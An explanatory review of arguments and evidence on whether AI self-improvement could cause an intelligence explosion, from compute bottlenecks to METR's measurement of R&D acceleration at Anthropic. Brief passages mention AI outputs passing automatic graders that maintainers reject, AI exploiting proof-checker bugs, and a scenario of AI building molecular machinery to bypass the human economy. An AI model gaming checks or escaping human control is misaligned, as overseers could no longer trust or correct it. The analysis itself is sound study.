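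- If it is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu used price changes to estimate how well compute substitutes for researchers. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. If companies need the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should have changed little. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, one per company per year.

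One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace compute. The estimate fell to −0.10 when the study replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, each of which needs more compute as models get larger. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra experiments. The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages.

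Neither result is reliable enough to settle the matter. The staff numbers include people who do not work on research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in a different way. That puts it below the critical value of 1, though 0.89 is close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance.

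*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might improve these predictions.

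Compute could also limit progress after researchers have found a good idea, because some improvements help much only in large models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps far more when there is plenty of compute for training than when there is little. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that one kind of software efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If most good ideas are like this, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of improvements they could use. But researchers may have found such ideas because they were building large models, and with fixed compute they might look for other kinds. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

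### When AI improves only part of the work

The calculations so far assume that AI can do all the research. If people still have to do some of it, their part limits how much faster research can go. For example, if AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that friction will prevent a fast takeoff. He agrees that models are becoming central to the development of their successors, but a fast takeoff would require each model to help more than the one before, without friction building up. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

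One obstacle to rapid self-improvement is that AI is best at improving a single measure, such as how accurately a model predicts text. A model with a better score isn't always more useful, and the best human researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert says that in post-training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant, most of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at other things. During his doctorate, many people expected software known as "AutoML" to take over the design of AI models, but it never changed how he worked.

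Lambert's second friction is that each extra AI agent helps less. A researcher may get a lot done with three or four agents, but few people can make good use of thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of several hundred worthwhile tasks a day. AI systems could set the tasks instead, but similar models tend to produce similar ideas. With a λ of 0.6 to allow for this duplication, a hundred times as many researchers make progress about 16 times as fast. Lambert's third friction, which he considers less important, is that managers will still decide who gets expensive compute.

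Lambert draws on his experience of building models and does not measure any of these effects. His argument depends most on the claim that AI will not soon match the best researchers' judgement, and there is some evidence against that. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. They also note that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Lambert himself thinks that even "lossy" progress could produce AI that can replace most remote workers.

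Cunningham and colleagues explain how partial automation could produce a "growth spurt" that then stalls. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises about 1.8-fold. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total only to 50.5 units. Overall efficiency can't more than double, however much AI improves that process. Progress would look impressive at first and then nearly stop, unless AI began to improve the other process too.

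Improvement can also reach a limit. Software that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of networks. Early gains could therefore mislead people about how long the acceleration will last.

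The best answer to all these arguments is that the share of research tasks only people can do will shrink. In the Amdahl's law example, research could go ten times faster when people did a tenth of the work. If their share fell to a hundredth, the limit would rise to a hundred times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this process. As software improves in the model, the same compute supplies more research and people's share of tasks shrinks. An explosion requires that share to shrink fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept this reasoning but say that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow progress. The paper's model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it does not address the previous objection.

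### How long each round takes

Some steps in research take time no matter how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important of these, since they can last three months or more. A company can improve a model after its main training without starting again, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but it's unclear how much either would help.

Ord shows why the length of these steps matters. A company has to finish an improvement and put it to use before it can benefit, but the growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as though each small gain helped with the next one immediately. Ord calls the time needed to go round the loop once the "generation time", a term from the study of populations and epidemics.

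The main result is a theorem about growth towards a vertical asymptote, in which capability passes every finite level before some fixed date. This happens only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that their sum is finite, even over infinitely many rounds.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, so the second takes 6 months, the third takes 3, and so on. The total never exceeds 24 months, so infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If every round adds the same amount of capability, capability grows without limit as the end of the second year approaches, even though the gain per round stays constant.

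Suppose instead that the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, so that the first four rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. The first two rounds take as long as before, and the time per round still falls towards zero, but the total time has no limit. The first hundred rounds take just over five years and the first million about 14 years. Infinitely many rounds would never finish, so there can be no asymptote, however large the gain from each round.

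Even an r above 1 does not lead to an asymptote if the time between generations cannot shrink to zero, and Ord thinks there is almost certainly such a minimum. An AI system might redesign the tools around itself in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements unless the model changed as well. Better methods for the main training of a model take months to develop, and new ways of making chips can take decades.

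But growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose that each round takes three months and squares capability on some scale. Starting from 10, capability would be 100 after three months, 10,000 after six months and 10 quadrillion after a year. Ord considers growth of this general kind the default whenever returns are high enough but each generation takes some minimum time.

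Ord thinks progress in a plausible explosion would speed up as automation shortened the loop, settle into a fast exponential when the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off. In the exponential phase, if each round took a month and improved software by 30 percent, software would become about 23 times as efficient every year. Ord also points out that speeding up human research tenfold, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year. The theorem is therefore an argument against infinite growth, which nobody in the debate expects, and does little to rule out years of progress in a few months.

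### Experiments on the compute question

Better data could narrow the disagreement about compute more than the disagreements over the other objections. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

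The survey would be easy to run but might not reveal much. According to the formula, doubling the researchers would make progress 1.41 times as fast if the elasticity were 1, 1.40 times if it were 0.83 and 1.33 times if it were 0.5. Few managers could estimate the effect that precisely, yet an elasticity of 1 allows unlimited acceleration and one of 0.5 limits it to a doubling. The predicted speeds differ widely only when the ratio of labour to compute changes a great deal.

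Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets at random, which could provide that kind of test. Cutting a team's compute to a hundredth changes the ratio of compute to researchers as much as hiring a hundred times as many researchers. If the formula is right, the team's progress would fall to 10 percent of its former pace with an elasticity of 1, to 6 percent with 0.83 and to 2 percent with 0.5. An experiment could plausibly detect differences of that size.

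They also propose controlled tests of how much software progress comes from better training data. If a large share does, they would think an explosion less likely. A third set of experiments would check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually did, automated researchers could do most of their work with little compute. Only a few companies could test this at the largest scale, because it would take as much compute as training a leading model.

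## Objections from the complexity of the real world

Even if an AI company overcame every limit on research and made its software a thousand times as efficient within a year, many sceptics would doubt that its systems could soon cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large manufacturer. They argue that competence in most fields requires things a data centre lacks, including experience of the work and time for experiments. These objections are compatible with an explosion in AI research itself but, if correct, could greatly limit its effects on other fields.

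### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a well-known version of this case in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), arguing that a brain works only as part of a larger system. The human brain comes with built-in expectations of hands and a movable head, so a newborn's brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild cannot learn language when they return to society. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known fewer than 5,000 words and had nothing to read.

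Chollet concludes that people's surroundings limit what they achieve more than their brains do. People with very high IQs do not take over the world. No individual could have invented AI alone, since it took billions of people thousands of years, using books, computers and science. He expects AI systems to join this collective effort, in which people already use better tools to make better tools, and he expects progress to remain roughly linear.

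He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His answer to the theorem uses coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, a simple rule known as Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as:

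(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule estimates the chance of heads at about two-thirds. If the coin is fair, the rule does no better than guessing, and neither does any other method. If the coin is biased, the estimate moves towards the true bias, whether that favours heads or tails. A person can do more, for example by noticing when heads and tails alternate. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible sequence, and almost all of them have no pattern. The real world has many patterns, which is why human reasoning still worked on the Moon.

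That answers the argument from the theorem, and Yudkowsky's reply about high IQs is also strong. All human brains have roughly the same size and design, so the achievements of the cleverest people are poor evidence about a system that might be far larger and faster. Similarly, the achievements of the smartest chimpanzees would have been poor evidence about whether people could build a rocket.

Yudkowsky then points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything human players had learned over many generations. A single system can therefore overtake a whole civilisation on some problems, and Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why scientific investigation should be different. One possible reason is that the rules of Go are completely known, so the program could play millions of perfectly realistic games, whereas nobody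 can simulate a hospital or an election that accurately.

Yudkowsky also guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but could not do new physics or biology experiments, AI progress might go only 50 times as fast. That is much faster than Chollet would expect, but it would still mean that the researchers' surroundings cancel out 95 percent of the extra speed.

Chollet's argument gives a reason to think that a mind needs contact with a field to become good at it, which would slow any attempt to master every field from inside one data centre. But it doesn't show that human ability is close to a ceiling, or how much contact a mind needs. As Yudkowsky says, needing some experience does not mean needing decades of it.

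### Intelligence as a social product

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) develops the idea that civilisation, rather than any single mind, solves problems. Evans and colleagues describe earlier intelligence explosions as the appearance of new social units. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law let institutions make plans that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the accounting system worked anyway. They expect the next explosion to resemble a growing city, with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, and think the idea of a single vast mind is almost certainly wrong.

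Some of the researchers' evidence comes from AI models. When models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through a problem, they produce something like a debate between several points of view, although nobody trained them to do this. The researchers deliberately encouraged this behaviour and found that it accounts for the models' better accuracy on hard problems.

This is a reasonable argument against a lone genius machine, but it does little to rule out a fast intelligence explosion. The debate in DeepSeek-R1 happens inside one model. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. A company could build a society of such agents in its own data centre, without waiting for anyone outside.

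Large groups of people can also be bad at combining their abilities. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online with guidance from four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes this failure to the slowness of human speech, which would not hold back AI copies. The social account gives a reason to expect a slower explosion only if the society has to include people. Evans and colleagues expect it to include them but don't show that this is necessary.

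### The Goodhart singularity

A more serious obstacle is that most kinds of work leave few records for AI to learn from. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies this to an AI system that improves itself in isolation. Its test scores would suggest that it was approaching superintelligence, but the improvement would not carry over to work outside the laboratory. The argument has five steps:

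1. AI systems become good at the things they have a chance to practise.
2. For most work, AI companies have descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of people doing the work.
3. More efficient learning cannot make up for data that do not exist.
4. Simulations cannot supply the data either. Automated researchers could not tell whether they had simulated an unfamiliar task correctly, and some information, such as what customers will prefer, does not exist until a product reaches the market.
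5. AI will therefore get the data it needs only by working throughout the economy.

Coding is the main exception, because code is itself text and the internet contains a vast amount of it. Reed thinks that training a language model for most other work is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model that could predict every word of a president's biography would not have the skills to become president.

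Reed's evidence is that today's systems are very uneven. They can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Much recent progress also comes from practice tasks that people build by hand. An engineer at Mechanize, which makes these tasks, spends about a week on one that corrects a single failure in a leading model.

Even in coding, test scores can mislead. Reed reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation always leave a gap between a trained model and its intended objective. That gap would affect systems in everyday use as well as isolated ones, so it doesn't favour either kind.

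Reed's argument is weakest where it treats scarce data as if there were none. Presidents, for example, take office without having practised the job, so they rely on related experience and learn the rest from a small number of cases. The objection therefore depends on how well AI can transfer skills from one field to another. Reed reasonably argues that if training on practice tasks produced broad skills, AI companies would probably have demonstrated it by now. But Reed calls the claim that companies lack the right data partly a guess. The leading companies already have customers and use their own systems for coding and some legal and marketing work, so they are far from isolated.

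### Ways around the shortage of data

One way around the shortage is to learn more from each example. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that people need very little practice to operate today's robots by remote control. The hardware is therefore good enough for useful work, but the robots can't learn as well as people do. Until they can, companies have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach them to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

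If automated researchers discovered such a method, AI would need much less real-world data. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, finds such a discovery very implausible, because systems that cannot learn as well as a child would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Reed adds that the researchers could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. That seems too strong, because they could test a method inside the data centre on thousands of unfamiliar games, programming languages and branches of mathematics. Success on those tests would be a good sign, though it wouldn't guarantee success in a hospital.

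Simulation can also help, though it rarely matches the world exactly. A robot can practise for millions of steps and still make mistakes when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a newsletter from New York University's data science centre, describes a model that responds to such surprises while it is planning. A rough simulation followed by quick corrections may be enough when mistakes are obvious and do little harm, but it is less useful when they do serious harm or take years to show up.

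Another reply is that AI does have to learn from deployment but could do so extremely fast. A million copies of a system, each working for one day, would gather more than 2,700 years of experience, and a company could combine what they learned in one model. Patel expects this to be the main source of improvement once AI can learn as people do, though with diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth might see little that the others had missed. If total learning grew with the square root of the number of copies, a million copies would learn about 32 times as much as a thousand.

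AI systems cannot yet learn on the job as people do. Many keep written notes from one session to the next. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel compares this to a line of saxophone students who each get one session and leave notes for the next. However good the notes were, no student would play well on the first attempt. Lambert disagreed, arguing on Interconnects that models mostly need better access to relevant information. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the heads of AI companies are also divided. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence agreed with Patel that the lack of on-the-job learning is a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more optimistic. In December 2025, Patel thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

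If systems did learn this way, companies would have a strong reason to release their best models early. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. With continual learning, a company that waited that long would lose four months of experience. The need for real-world data therefore makes it less likely that one company could secretly develop a system that is superhuman in every field. That need doesn't prevent rapid economic change and might even encourage it, because the company with the most customers would have the most to learn from. In 2025 Patel expected competition to prevent a runaway lead, but by August 2026 he thought that the advantages of being ahead would grow.

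### Systems that resist prediction

More data will not help much if a system is inherently hard to predict. If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 73 percent of the time. Laplace's rule gets close to this limit after a couple of hundred tosses, and greater intelligence adds almost nothing. Chollet has since made a similar point about intelligence in general. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but considers Chollet's view mostly wrong.

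Weather is also hard to predict because small errors grow. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. This helps explain the merely linear gains in weather prediction that Thorstad cites as an example.

Markets and wars are harder still because the other participants react. Reed spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finds the plans almost useless after five minutes. The plans of an AI system that had spent a year improving itself in isolation might prove similarly useless against real opponents.

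However, people can often control something without predicting it. An air conditioner keeps a house cool whatever the weather. Yudkowsky observes that people in 1517 would not have recognised its design as a way to cool a house, because they did not know how pressure affects temperature. A more capable AI might find solutions that people today would not recognise. In a contest, it would only have to predict a little better than its rivals or react faster. Unpredictability is therefore a bigger problem for a long secret plan that has to work the first time than for ordinary economic work, which people already do without knowing the future.

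### Mathematics and medicine

How quickly AI can improve in a field depends heavily on how long it takes to test an idea. In mathematics, this can take minutes, because a computer can check each step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof, 17 million lines long in Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

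The developers of Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds and another about 28 minutes.

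With feedback this fast, an AI system can test an idea, correct it and try again many times a day without contact with the outside world. In 2017 Chollet wrote that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer its author thought the prediction had clearly failed, but on looking again found the case more ambiguous.

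Goodhart's law applies even to mathematics. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a guide to interpreting computer-checked proofs, lists fewer than half of OpenAI's papers as having Lean code and reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the others because of a sign error. The guide also reports, in a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI became very good at finding bugs in them during 2026, which led Breitner to write a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability. But a computer can help find and fix all these problems, often within days.

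Drug development is much slower because researchers have to see what happens to patients. Suppose that 10 percent of people with a heart condition have a heart attack within three years, and that a new drug lowers this to 8 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group. If AI designed a drug that lowered the figure to 5 percent, about 430 in each group would be enough, but the researchers would still have to wait to see who had a heart attack. With more patients, they could stop after one year, but they would miss any benefits or harms that appeared later.

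Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, four to find it and six to test it. If AI found the drug instantly, development would still take six years, making it only about 1.7 times as fast. AI could increase the number of new drugs by much more. If one candidate in ten now passes its trials and AI raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Reed cites Amodei's expectation that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade. That would transform medicine, but over years rather than months. A realistic simulation of the human body might shorten the trials, but researchers would need a lot of experimental data to build it and further trials to check whether it was reliable.

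Most fields fall somewhere between mathematics and medicine:

| Field | How researchers find out whether something works | Usual wait | Can they do this inside a data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Run a proof checker | Minutes to hours | Yes, if the proof is in a language like Lean |
| Software | Run tests, then see how people use it | Seconds for tests, months for users | Partly |
| AI research | Train and test a model | Hours to months | Mostly, with enough chips |
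| Robotics | Try the task in many places | Minutes for each attempt | Partly, by simulation |
| Drug development | Run trials in people | Years | No |

AI research gets feedback almost as quickly as mathematics does, so slow feedback in other fields would not stop an intelligence explosion in software. An AI company could make years' worth of progress in mathematics and programming while its first new drugs were still in trials.

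Construction and supply chains cause similar delays. A factory needs a site, electricity and machines from other companies, and it cannot open until all of these are ready. Yudkowsky replies that people usually find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy is still growing and did not run out of wheat in 1200. But that growth has been slow compared with an explosion in software. He also suggests that an AI able to design proteins could build its own molecular machinery and do without most of the human economy. It would have to get the designs right with very few experiments, and the two sides disagree about whether that is possible.

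Growth could be much faster once AI controlled more of the physical work. If every robot factory could make everything needed for another one each year, one factory would become about a thousand in ten years. The first few would still take years to build, so physical delays would hold back the early economic effects of rapid AI self-improvement more than the later ones.

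## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies can test most research ideas quickly, so if AI has begun to speed up its own development, the effect should appear first inside those companies. Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from the companies themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic opened its records to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

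### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

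METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. METR stressed its uncertainty and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case relies mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic keeps its own version. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

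When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, in which case 1.9 is too high, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

Unreleased models make a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump when Anthropic built Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Training a much larger model can produce such a jump once. But the later internal models continued along the steeper trend line, and adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

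The benchmarks cover a narrow range of work. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures of AI progress and found it on three, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed a steady trend. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies train them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of older data for that test, so it could have missed a change.

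*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, with other causes playing a larger part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can compare the benchmark trend with public scores, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80 percent estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

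Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the company's best estimate in the private version was just under 2 and that it considered a higher figure plausible, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

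### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

Progress comes from training compute as well as software, and the researchers improve only the software. If each used to supply half of the progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

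Software progress requires both research labour and compute for experiments. Cotra treats them as equally important, using the Cobb-Douglas formula. If only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

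A tenfold uplift in this sense would require each researcher to think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast. That is more than a tenfold increase in staff would achieve, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Small changes to the starting figure have large effects. The table applies Cotra's method to METR's range, assuming that software previously accounted for half of progress. It leaves out the final adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

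| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in software progress | Research uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Researchers also disagree about how much labour must speed up to double the pace of overall progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that it would take a speedup of about fivefold, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at about eightfold. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift of about fourfold that it then observed. If Anthropic was right, even a twelvefold uplift could not have doubled the pace, and something else must have contributed. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's figure.

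Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It will compound only if each improvement in the models produces a large enough improvement in the next ones, which the arithmetic for the present doubling does not establish.

### How much of the credit belongs to chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves less than half the credit. If AI lets researchers design and code three times as many experiments, the company has a strong reason to give them three times as much compute to run them. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to:

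labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45 percent. Applying labour's 55 percent share to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent to AI.

Labour's share would be larger if Anthropic expanded its research compute by less. For example, if AI raised research labour ninefold and the company only tripled the compute for experiments, labour would account for 71 percent of the joint effect, or 57 percent of the whole acceleration. A company might well limit research compute in this way, because chips are scarce and it also needs them to serve customers.

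METR's finding about training compute does not refute Tadepalli's argument, since a company can expand its experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster. The public spending figures don't settle the matter either, because they include the cost of serving customers. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. Steady fourfold growth would explain fast progress but not an acceleration. For that, research compute must have grown faster than it did before, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the allocation of the company's compute as one of three measures for the public to track,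 so better evidence may follow.

If Tadepalli is right, researchers would need to be only three times as fast, not ten, because tripling both labour and compute triples software progress. That is before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. One could reply that AI still caused the whole speed-up, because Anthropic would not have bought the extra chips without it. That is a reasonable way to count for a regulator asking what caused the acceleration, but only the part that comes from labour is relevant to whether AI could keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips.

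### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback loop directly. They asked whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. In their calibration the answer depends on three quantities:

1. How much software efficiency rises when research effort rises. This is the returns to research effort, r.
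2. How much research effort rises when the models become more capable.
3. How much more capable the models become when software efficiency rises.

Multiplying them gives the strength of the loop, which has to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating without outside help.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the ECI and use Epoch AI's data on training compute to estimate that the link from efficiency to capability has a strength of 6.5. This means that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.

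They had almost no evidence for the remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculated how large it would need to be to pass the threshold. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

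They then made a rough estimate of the actual effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI gave engineers any clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

This is about 9 percent a point. The strength of the loop is therefore 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

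A loop of 0.6 still speeds up progress, because a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent. If staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, software progress in this simple model eventually runs 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop. That is close to the software speed-up in Cotra's calculation, so METR's doubling could be real and mostly due to AI even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

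The estimate of 0.6 is fragile. The next table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the calibration | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Engineers' true uplift was twofold | 0.3 |
| The fourfold uplift applies only to labour, with a weight of 0.55 in research | 0.3 |
| Uplift was twelvefold over the same 16 points | 1.0 |
| Software efficiency has grown tenfold a year | 1.2 |

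Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and note that labour is only one input to research. Both points suggest that the feedback loop was weaker than r = 0.6 over the whole period. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but efficiency growth has not sped up, r is lower.

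Other evidence suggests the opposite. Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold growth in efficiency covers every stage of building a model, whereas the threefold figure covers only the main stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each extra point to keep increasing. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

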